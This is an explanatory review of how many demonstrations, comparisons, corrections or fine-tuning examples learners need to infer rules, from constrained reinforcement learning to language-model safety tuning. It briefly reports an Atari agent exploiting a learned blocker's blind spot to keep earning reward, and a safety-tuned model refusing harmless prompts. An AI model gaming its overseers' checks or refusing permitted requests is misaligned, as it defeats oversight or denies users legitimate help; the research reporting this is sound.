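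SafeQIL lowers its estimate of an action's value when the robot is in a state unlike those in the demonstrations, which encourages the robot to return to familiar states. It doesn't try to state a rule. This method was safer than training on reward alone in every task, but its reward was below the human level in three of the four tasks and slightly negative in two. Forty demonstrations were thus too few for any of these methods to match people on both safety and performance. The comparison used only that number, so it doesn't show how many would have been enough.

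### Learners that explore for themselves

Theoretical guarantees for this kind of inference are often stated in terms of something other than the number of demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) counts each step of exploration as a sample. In each step, the learner tries an action in an environment it doesn't know, then sees what happens and what the expert would have done in the same situation.

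The learner's aim is to recover the whole set of rules that could explain the expert's choices, with an error of at most ε in the long-run cost it assigns to any action. Yue and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed is at most of the order of

|S||A| / (g²ε²)

multiplied by factors for the length of the task and the sizes of the rewards and costs. Here |S| is the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. The quantity g is the smallest nonzero difference in long-run reward between any action and the expert's own choice.

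Here g is how much the expert would gain by breaking the rule. When g is small, the learner needs precise estimates to notice that the expert gave anything up, and halving g can quadruple the number of samples. Task length matters even more, since doubling the number of steps the learner has to look ahead multiplies the bound by about 64. The bound is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that so many samples are necessary.

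Yue and colleagues also designed a learner that explores only policies that might still be the best. On four small grids, it needed fewer samples than the five other exploration strategies tested. On two of the grids, the rules it inferred never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden squares made no difference to the expert's best route. More exploration doesn't solve that problem, because the expert's choices don't show whether those squares are forbidden.

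Exploration also carries risks. To learn what happens when it forwards a customer's message, the office agent would have to forward one. It could do this safely only in a simulation of the firm, with an employee available to say what they would do at each step.

### Telling a rule from a preference

All these methods face the objection that the same behaviour could come from a different reward and no rule. An employee who never forwards customers' messages may be obeying a rule, or may just dislike doing it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the objection is often correct. Under the maximum-entropy model and others like it, an agent that maximises reward while keeping some quantity under a cap behaves exactly like an agent with no cap whose reward includes a suitable penalty on that quantity.

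In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two actions, and the second is worth 2 points more. A maximum-entropy agent would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a rule caps it at 75%. An agent with no rule would also choose the second action 75% of the time if it were worth only 1.10 points more. These two agents behave identically, so a learner can't distinguish them however many demonstrations it sees. Even if the learner knows about the cap, it can't recover the reward, because any advantage of at least 1.10 points produces the same 75%.

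The learner can still get enough demonstrations to imitate the expert. When it knows the rule but not the reward, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this many are sufficient for its behaviour to come within ε of the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward:

N = (32R²/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

In this formula, d is the number of features the reward can depend on and R is the largest value any of them takes. With d = 10, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, N is 19,173. But the guarantee holds only under the same rule and in the same environment, so a learner can meet it without finding the right explanation.

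One reply is to restrict what the reward can depend on. A firm might assume that its employees care only about how long a task takes and whether the contractor is satisfied, and that they don't dislike forwarding itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the features in the reward are distinct enough from those in the rule, demonstrations identify the reward exactly. But their proof assumes that the learner already knows the rule, which the office agent still has to infer. The assumption about what employees care about also has to come from a source other than the demonstrations.

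It may be better to watch people in different circumstances. In the two-action example, if the cap were lifted, the agent that had been obeying a rule would move to 88% and the other would stay at 75%. About 56 choices would then be enough, on average, to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if two rewards differ by more than a constant, some change in the rules or in the effects of actions will make them lead to different behaviour. In the firm example, a learner could check whether employees happily forward customers' messages to colleagues inside the firm. If they do, a general dislike of forwarding is a poor explanation.

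Demonstrators with different aims provide similar evidence. Suppose another agent prefers the second action by 4 points instead of 2, and also chooses it 75% of the time. The first agent's behaviour fits a penalty of 0.90 points, and the other's fits a penalty of 2.90. No single penalty explains both, but a shared cap of 75% does. Lindner and colleagues prove that a single penalty can also fail to explain agents that maximise reward exactly. More seriously, they find that such an agent mixes two actions only if both are equally good, so always taking the capped action is also optimal. A learner that infers only a reward may then choose that policy and break the rule.

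A complete ban is harder than a cap to distinguish from a preference. Each time an employee refuses to forward a message when forwarding it would have been useful, the learner can conclude that any penalty must be larger than the benefit. Refusals when more is at stake raise the minimum penalty, but no finite number of them can show that no benefit would justify breaking the rule. If the firm's records contain only minor requests, an agent that has studied them all still can't tell whether it should forward a customer's message to save an important contract.

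## Learning a rule from comparisons and corrections

A firm can find out whether its staff would forward a customer's message to save an important contract without waiting for such a case to arise. It can show an employee two drafts for that case, one that forwards the message and one that summarises it, and ask which is better. It can also have an employee watch the agent work and step in when the agent is about to break the rule. Both methods give the agent feedback on actions that careful employees never take and so never demonstrate.

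### From choices to scores

Most methods that learn from comparisons use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and assumes that people usually, but not always, prefer the option with the higher score. Only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. This is the maximum-entropy model from the previous section, applied to a choice between two options.

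A learner fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose a draft's score is its helpfulness minus a penalty if it breaks the rule, and the rule allows employees to forward suppliers' messages but not customers'. Comparisons of drafts for suppliers' messages show that forwarding is worth 1 point more than summarising. For customers' messages, employees prefer the summary 88% of the time, which means it scores 2 points higher than forwarding. The penalty must therefore be 3 points. With 100 comparisons of customers' messages, the margin of error on the 2-point gap is about 0.6 points, and halving that margin takes 400 comparisons.

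A pair of drafts gives direct evidence about the rule only if exactly one of them breaks it. If both do, the penalty lowers both scores equally and the gap stays the same, and if neither does, no penalty applies. These other pairs can show only how much people value qualities such as helpfulness and clarity.

### How few random pairs are informative

Suppose the firm picks ordinary tasks at random and an agent without the rule writes two drafts for each.

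1. The task contains an exposure with probability q = 1/200.
2. At an exposure, exactly one of the two drafts breaks the rule with probability 2t(1 − t) = 2 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.32.
3. The share of informative pairs is therefore 0.32/200 = 0.16%, or 1 in 625.

Ten thousand comparisons would include about 16 informative ones, so the firm would need 62,500 comparisons to get the 100 informative ones in the example above. The share of informative comparisons peaks at 1 in 400, when the temptation t is 1/2. It falls as the agent improves, to about 1 in 10,000 once the agent breaks the rule at only 1 exposure in 100.

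Asking for more drafts per task helps a little. With six drafts, 1 task in 271 gives at least one informative pair, but employees still spend most of their time ranking drafts for tasks unrelated to the rule.

### How coverage affects the number of comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how many comparisons a learner needs when each score is a weighted sum of d known features. To choose options whose average true score is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs on the order of

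Λ² × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

comparisons. Halving ε quadruples the number, as it does for labels that are close to coin flips. Λ (lambda) measures coverage, and it is large when the comparisons say little about the kinds of action that the best policy takes. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this dependence on Λ, d and ε by more than a constant factor.

Coverage also determines how well a learner can estimate the penalty. The information about a feature depends on the average squared difference in that feature between the two options. If the feature is 1 for a draft that breaks the rule and 0 for any other, this average is the share of informative pairs. If only 1 pair in 625 is informative, the error in the estimated penalty is 25 times as large as it would be if every pair were informative. The learner then needs 625 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

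A cautious learner may not need an accurate penalty. The guarantee applies to a learner that marks down options it has little evidence about. Because the best policy never forwards a customer's message, Λ can be small even if the comparisons hardly cover forwarding. A learner that takes the best-fitting scores at face value lacks this protection. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which such a learner's expected loss never falls below 0.1, however many comparisons it has. Something similar could happen at the firm if forwarding appeared in only one comparison and the employee happened to prefer it. Forwarding would get a high score, and thousands of comparisons between other drafts would not correct it.

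Strict rules are particularly hard to measure. Employees prefer the permitted draft 99.3% of the time if the gap is 5 points, and 99.995% of the time if it is 10 points. Telling these two gaps apart with odds of 20 to 1 takes about 450 informative pairs, or 280,000 random ones. Comparisons, like demonstrations, therefore make it hard to distinguish a complete ban from a large penalty.

Zhu and colleagues assume that all reviewers use the same scores. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, allow reviewers to have different goals, as long as they share a prohibition. If the penalty for breaking it is large enough, every reviewer prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a single score fitted to unlimited comparisons also ranks all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones. For tasks of 16 steps, each worth up to 1 point either way, a penalty above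 32 points is enough. But if one group of reviewers supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the fitted ranking is the same as that group's, whatever the other reviewers prefer. These results assume unlimited data, so they don't establish how many comparisons are enough.

### Separate labels for harm

An employee who says which draft is better overall may be judging helpfulness, compliance with the rule or both. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and harm separately. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give responses people prefer.) For each prompt, Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote three to six responses. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or harmful, then compared pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Six responses make 15 pairs, so one prompt could produce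 6 labels and 30 comparisons.

Comparisons alone can't show where harm begins, because adding 10 points to every Bradley–Terry score changes no prediction. Dai and colleagues used the labels to set that point. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a harm score of zero and lies on the border between safe and harmful. A positive score then means that a response is harmful.

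They trained the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. They had chosen many of these prompts to elicit harm, so the figures are closer to violation rates on such prompts than to overall violation rates.

When crowdworkers gave a single overall judgement instead, training improved harmlessness much less. They also agreed with each other less often, in 61.65% of cases, compared with 69.00% when judging helpfulness and 66.53% when judging safety. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score also did worse, at all seven multiples the researchers tried.

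Informative pairs became scarce, as expected from the arithmetic above. The model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well, so from the second round the researchers wrote new attacks to provoke harmful responses. A later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), also keeps judgements of helpfulness and harm separate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to stay within its limit.

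### When a correct ranking understates the risk

A limit on average harm works only if the harm scores are the right size as well as in the right order. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley–Terry scores are often too small for the worst accidents. One collision can lead to several more, so a few runs may do far more harm than the rest. Suppose nine runs out of ten do 10 points of harm each and the tenth does 150. The average is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. A model that gives the tenth run only 60 points still ranks the runs correctly, but its average is 15, so the agent wrongly appears to meet the limit.

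To address this, they push the scores of unsafe runs well above the border instead of just over it. They prove that this raises the learned cost of every unsafe run, though the new cost may still be inaccurate.

Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with 20,000 queries per task. In each query, a program with access to the true costs compared two runs and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The table gives the average true cost per run after training. RLSF is an earlier method that learns from the same kind of feedback but scores each step only as safe or unsafe.

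| Task | Limit | Learner that knows the true costs | Bradley–Terry | New method | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

The Bradley–Terry learner exceeded the limits by 20% to 35%. RLSF stayed far below them but accomplished little. Its average reward for pressing buttons was −2.01, compared with 8.73 for the new method. Prediction accuracy didn't reveal the Bradley–Terry model's violations. In the button task, its accuracy was 82%, slightly higher than the new method's 80%.

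Bradley–Terry scores don't always understate the risk by much. In one walking task, the average cost was 4.91, just under the limit of 5. The experiments measured average costs instead of violation rates and used error-free feedback. Every method had the same 20,000 queries, so the results don't show how quickly costs fall with more comparisons.

### When nobody labels the rule

One manager may want quick replies and another thorough ones, yet both will reject a draft that forwards a customer's message. Lin and Brown tested whether a learner can learn a prohibition from such shared rejections, without separate safety labels.

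The experiments used simulated users in six robot environments. In each environment, the users had two or four different goals, such as moving at different speeds, but all objected to the same unsafe actions. Each goal had 5,000 sets of 16 comparisons, for a total of 160,000 or 320,000 comparisons per environment. The learner inferred from each set what its user wanted, and learned a repertoire of behaviours that suited the different users. It then had to combine these behaviours to do new tasks, with a reward that took no account of safety.

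Two versions of the method averaged 3% and 2% as many violations as an agent that pursued only the task reward. Their rewards were 0.93 and 0.92, on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and a method that knows the rule earns 1. Fitting one score to all the comparisons and weighting it equally with the task reward gave 5% as many violations and a reward of 0.82. A learner trained only on comparisons about safety did better than any of these, with 1% as many violations and a reward of 1.04. Separate labels therefore still help, but a learner can achieve most of the benefit without them.

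When Lin and Brown reduced the number of comparisons, violations increased but task performance hardly changed. A firm that judged its agent by task performance might not notice that it had collected too few comparisons. Violations also increased when each user provided fewer comparisons, even though the total stayed the same. With only a few comparisons from each user, the learner may infer that a user approves of an unsafe run when the user only preferred it to a more unsafe one.

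A smaller test used 5,000 pairs of short texts about pets, and about half the pairs included one harmful text. An agent trained on the task reward alone chose the harmful text in 24% of test pairs, or about 48% of the pairs that contained one. Lin and Brown's learner almost never did. It earned a reward of 0.75, compared with the other agent's 0.95, but that was about the highest possible without choosing harmful texts. About 2,500 of the training pairs were informative, and the office firm would need about 1.6 million random pairs to get that many.

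### Corrections at the moment of a mistake

A correction shows when someone stepped in and what they did instead. Some methods use only the timing. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so it doesn't have to assume the person's action was good.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how well corrections can teach prohibitions in three Atari games. Players must not move the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot their own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. One of the researchers watched every frame for about four and a half hours and blocked each forbidden move just before it happened. A neural network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking. For Pong, it learned from about 20,000 labelled observations,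 of which only 120 showed forbidden moves.

The blocker stopped every forbidden move in Pong and Space Invaders. Without oversight, agents made more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 0.1.

An earlier Road Runner blocker failed because the agent found a case the blocker had not learned to recognise. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay the first level, where points were easy to earn. After 16 million frames, it discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The guarantees for labelled examples don't cover this situation, because the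 agent had an incentive to seek out the cases the blocker got wrong.

The blocker also has to stay in place permanently. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted the forbidden move in about 1 episode in 100. Once it stopped making the move, it no longer received the penalty and gradually forgot to avoid the move.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

time per label × observations per forbidden move × forbidden moves needed

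For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per forbidden move × 120 forbidden moves, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid most forbidden moves might attempt one in every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 such attempts would then take 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

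Supervising the office agent this way would also take a lot of time. Without the rule, the agent attempts a breach once in 1,000 tasks. If the firm needed 120 breaches and an employee took 30 seconds to check each task, the checking would take 1,000 hours. If the agent already broke the rule at only 1 exposure in 100, the checking would take 20,000 hours.

Later researchers have tried to reduce this labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) has the agent learn a model of its environment so it needs less oversight. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps a human as backup.

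### What one example of each kind is worth

The office agent example shows how the three kinds of evidence compare. The figures for comparisons assume that the penalty is either 3 points or zero and that forwarding is 1 point more helpful than summarising.

| Example | How often it arises | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of an exposure without a breach | 1 task in 200 | Multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 1.25 |
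| Comparison in which exactly one draft breaks the rule | 1 pair in 625 | Multiplies the odds by 3.3 if the employee prefers the permitted draft, or divides them by 6.1 if not |
| Correction of a breach | 1 task in 1,000 | Shows that this action is forbidden |

The more informative kinds of example are rarer, so the totals are similar. With demonstrations, the learner needs about 2,800 tasks to reach odds of 20 to 1, provided it recognises exposures. With comparisons, it needs about 2,300 random pairs to reach the same odds. The first correction comes after 1,000 tasks on average, but the firm has to allow 2,995 tasks to be 95% sure of getting one.

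The methods differ much more in the effort and risk they involve. Demonstrations are a by-product of ordinary work, while each comparison requires two drafts and a judgement. Corrections require someone to watch every task, and any breach that person misses is a real leak. But corrections show the learner its own mistakes, which demonstrations by careful employees may never do.

Even a correction doesn't show how far the rule extends. The agent can learn that it may still forward a supplier's invoice only by seeing someone forward one, or by trying to forward one itself and finding that the employee allows it.

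## How prior knowledge lets people learn a rule from a few cases

When a manager objects to a new employee forwarding one customer's complaint, the employee will usually stop forwarding customer messages of any kind but keep sending invoices to the accountant. To generalize this way from one correction, the employee must rely on expectations about what rules firms tend to have. Children also learn rules with little explanation. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly and, when they did, mostly used injunctions such as "don't!"

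### Weighing candidate rules

Bayesian rule learning combines such expectations with examples. Before seeing any examples, the learner gives each candidate rule a weight, called its prior probability. The learner then multiplies each weight by the probability of the examples under that rule and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The fewer cases a rule covers, the more probable it makes the examples that fit it. May (2023) explains this with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a six-sided die is (10/6)^12, or about 459, times as likely to produce them as a ten-sided one.

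The same reasoning applied to rules is called the size principle. If the examples are random draws from the cases a rule covers, n examples that fit both a narrower rule and a wider one favour the narrower rule by

(size of the wider rule / size of the narrower rule)^n

Suppose customers' messages make up a quarter of everything staff could forward outside the firm. A manager gives three examples of forbidden forwarding, all involving customers' messages. If the rule were "never forward anything outside the firm", three random examples would all involve customers' messages only 1 time in 64, whereas they always would if the rule were "never forward a customer's message outside the firm". The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 64 to 1.

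The size principle also explains why clean demonstrations are such weak evidence of the office agent's rule. They are drawn from the set of permitted actions, which the rule makes only slightly smaller, so each demonstration is almost as likely without the rule as with it.

In the manager's case, each example multiplies the odds on the narrower rule by four, so the number needed depends on the starting odds.

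| Starting odds on the narrower rule | Examples needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 20 to 1 in favour | 0 |
| Even | 3 |
| 100 to 1 against | 6 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 against | 13 |
| Not among the candidates | No number is enough |

A learner with no expectations would learn nothing useful. Partington and colleagues explain that if every possible set of cases is an equally likely candidate, the size principle favours the set that contains only the examples. The employee would conclude that the rule forbids forwarding those three messages and no others.

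### When the examples are not random draws

The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the cases the rule covers. Suppose the manager instead comments on one morning's mail, all of it from the complaints desk. Every example would involve a customer's message whichever rule is true, so the examples don't favor the narrower one. A learner that treats them as random draws will still favor the narrower rule by 64 to 1 after three examples, and by about a million to 1 after ten. If the wider rule is true, the learner will break it by forwarding suppliers' messages.

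With an incomplete archive of permitted conduct, the same mistake causes false prohibitions instead.

The learner can limit the damage by allowing for doubt about how the examples were chosen. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the manager's examples would all have involved customers' messages whatever the rule, three examples favour the narrower rule by only 8.8 to 1, and no number of such examples can push the ratio beyond 10 to 1.

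Theories of learning disagree about whether more examples should narrow a category. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, contrast leading models of categorization with leading models of generalization. In models that compare a new case with each remembered example, more examples nearby make the new case more likely to belong, whereas under the size principle they can make it less likely.

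### Doing something or letting it happen

A rule about customers' messages might only forbid staff from forwarding them, or it might also require staff to stop colleagues from doing so. The first version is narrower, because the second forbids everything the first does.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, studied how people choose between two such versions. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. If every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions that caused outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. They applied it to such failures only if the examples had included some.

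Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the size principle. But Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants settled on the narrower rule after a single example, which is only weak evidence under the size principle. If half of the cases under the wider rule are actions, one example of an action favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. A learner would already have to favour the narrower rule by 10 to 1 to end up at 20 to 1.

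Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from other rules, most of which forbid actions. In their experiments, participants who first learned three rules against both causing an outcome and letting it happen were more likely to interpret a new rule as forbidding both. Counting only the one example therefore leaves out the earlier rules from which people learned what to expect.

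The size principle can't fully explain how people learn rules. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails, so a theory also has to explain how people learn the wider rules. He adds that adults revise their rules when they notice inconsistencies, which is different from counting examples. *Learning social rules* raises the related objection that people ask what a rule is for. An employee who thinks the rule protects customers' privacy will know not to read a complaint aloud to a contractor over the telephone, even if no example involved a telephone.

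### How far people narrow a rule

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle directly, with 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8. Participants saw an island where two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived together. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were labelled as breaking a rule. They judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

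The researchers varied the size of the group that supplied the examples. If that group makes up 20% of the islanders, four random rule-breakers would rarely all belong to it unless the rule applied only to that group, but if it makes up 80%, they often would even if the rule applied to both groups. The table compares how often participants applied the rule to the other group with the predictions for a learner that starts with even odds on whether the rule applies to one group or both.

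| Share of islanders in the group shown breaking the rule | Prediction | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults narrowed the rule more when the group was smaller, but by much less than the size principle predicts. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

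However, a fixed bias can't fully explain the adults' answers. If we treat the percentages as strengths of belief, the adults' starting odds for the wider rule would have to be about 240 to 1 for the smallest group, 10 to 1 for the middle one and 2 to 1 for the largest. Doubt about how the researchers chose the examples would explain the answers better. A learner would give answers of 28%, 32% and 48% if it started with odds of 1.7 to 1 and thought there was a 23% chance that all four examples would come from one group whatever the rule was. The adults may also have differed from one another, with some ignoring the groups.

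When the examples came from the 20% group, younger children were also more likely to apply the rule to the other group. Children aged 5 and 6 did so in 66% of judgements, compared with 38% at ages 7 and 8. In an office, a learner like the younger children would wrongly treat more actions as prohibited, while one that narrowed rules as fast as the size principle allows would risk more violations.

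A rival account holds that children automatically tie rules to groups. Partington and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red ones. Automatic bias can't explain why group size mattered in the island study, since both groups wore ribbons equally often. But the island study used examples labelled as violations, whereas the berry experiments described what each group usually does, and children may handle the two kinds of evidence differently. The same team's meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), covers 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 and suggests that their judgements broadly fit the evidence they received.

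### Inferring a rule that does not exist

Young children sometimes infer a rule from a single action, even when no one teaches it to them or uses words such as "right" and "wrong" (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*).

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, went further and removed nearly every hint that a rule might exist. In their second experiment, an adult took some junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as using a branch to pull a piece of bark along. A puppet then got the same result in a different way. The researchers counted how often each of 48 three-year-olds objected over four trials.

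Children objected in about 20% of trials when they had happened to see the adult act deliberately, in about 23% when the adult had shown them the action, and in about 5% when the adult had done it by accident. In an earlier experiment with 48 other children, which used the adult's own tools and objects, the corresponding rates were higher (28%, 39% and 9%).

Neither experiment had a rule to learn, so these objections were false prohibitions. A child who expects deliberate actions to follow rules can learn a real rule from one example, but will also invent some. Objection rates were low, which Schmidt and colleagues suggest may be partly due to shyness. They counted remarks such as "Not like this!" as objections, but some children who said this may have been trying to help the puppet rather than enforce a rule.

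Researchers disagree about where such expectations come from. Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, challenges the prevailing evolutionary account of how people process norms and proposes an alternative. The answer affects how we count examples, because if children learn to expect rules, the experiences that taught them this should be counted even when they learn a new rule from one action.

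### A simulated newcomer with a list of rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that infers rules from what others do. In their simulated world, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from someone else's territory and one that requires cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them while collecting apples itself.

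The newcomer learns as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a probability of 5%.
2. For each norm, it works out how agents who want apples would act if they were following that norm.
3. It raises the norm's probability when the others' actions fit that prediction well, such as when an agent passes up an apple on someone else's land, and lowers it when they fit badly.
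4. It obeys every norm whose probability reaches 95%.

Raising the probability of a norm from 5% to 95% takes evidence that is 361 times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. The newcomer reached 95% for most of the five norms within 300 steps, but it also adopted many norms that nobody was following. The table gives averages over 13 runs.

| Steps watched | Share of the five real norms learned | Share of the newcomer's norms that were real |
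|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

On these averages, the newcomer ended up with about 13 norms, about nine of which were not among the five. Some of the extra norms were harmless because they followed from real ones. For example, a cleaner who must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty must also do so when it is more than 40% dirty. The newcomer held both norms because it updated each one separately, so accepting one didn't make it less likely to accept the other.

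Other extra norms were mistakes. In some runs, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone move in those conditions because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. This false norm would do no harm until the cleaners fell behind, and then the newcomer would stand still instead of helping.

The newcomer also made the opposite mistake of doubting a norm that did exist. This norm required farmers to pay their cleaner, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that the norm did not exist, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the norm was only 40%.

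Norms that rarely applied were harder to pass on. In another experiment, new agents gradually replaced old ones and had to learn from those still present. A ban on taking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role, such as cleaning, died out even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers often had only one other agent in the same role to watch. Agents also sometimes dropped a duty halfway through because they kept changing which uncertain norms to follow. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no norms to copy, the learners still came to agree on some, many of them useless.

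### Comparing 300 steps with millions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that model-free learners need, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error without a model of how their world works. The figure of millions comes from earlier research, because the experiment did not include a model-free learner in the same world.

The Bayesian newcomer also had much less left to learn than a model-free learner. It began with the list of norms, a working model of its world, knowledge of the other agents' goals and a built-in preference for complying. It could see everything the others did, and it assumed that they all followed the same norms. A model-free learner has to learn from experience both how to get apples and which ways of getting them bring punishment. The Bayesian learner needs less data, but its planning and updating take more computation per step.

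The list alone greatly reduces the data the newcomer needs. Although any combination of the 68 norms is possible, ln|H|, the term for the number of candidates in the earlier formula, is only about 47. The list also limits what the newcomer can learn. If the agents had followed a norm that isn't on the list, such as one against standing in the river, the newcomer could have watched them for a million steps without learning it.

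The experiment shows that a learner with suitable prior knowledge can learn most of a small set of rules from a few hundred observations, but it doesn't show that Bayesian updating is thousands of times better at extracting information from examples. To test that, researchers would have to give both learners the same prior knowledge, or have them learn a rule that neither has reason to expect.

The same caution applies to people, and to language models, which get their prior knowledge from pretraining. Most adults already expect customers' messages to be confidential, so an employee who learns the office rule from one correction has shown little about how well they learn. A rule against forwarding messages that arrived on a Tuesday would be a harder test. Suppose an employee at first thinks a ban on all forwarding is a million times more likely than a ban on forwarding Tuesday's messages,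 and a fifth of all messages arrive on Tuesdays. The employee would then need 11 random examples of forbidden forwarding, all involving Tuesday messages, to favour the Tuesday rule by at least 20 to 1.

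## How many examples language models need

A language model gets most of its prior knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Researchers have counted these examples mainly for one rule, that the model should not help with harmful requests. A typical training example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. The tests also consist of harmful requests, so every test case is an exposure and the share of unsafe answers is a violation rate.

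### The first dose curves

*LIMA* (2023), which made an early case for small training sets, describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The model's answers were generally better than those of a rival with 52 times as much fine-tuning data. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. With only 10 malicious prompts, the true rate of safe responses to such prompts could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

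In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in the safety examples came from a collection in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. The tests included 100 malicious instructions, 178 requests for hateful claims, 40 instructions on controversial subjects, 100 harmful questions and 100 requests to justify physically dangerous advice.

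Trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its average harm score, a rating by another model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Bianchi and colleagues note that this agrees with Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, which found that safety data does little damage to helpfulness if the training also includes enough helpful answers. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", as harmful because they resembled harmful ones.

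In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) compared this method with one of their own by counting harmful answers to 518 prompts after training. Their method collects harmful answers from an unsafe version of the model and, without using any refusals, trains the model to avoid those answers and others with similar meanings.

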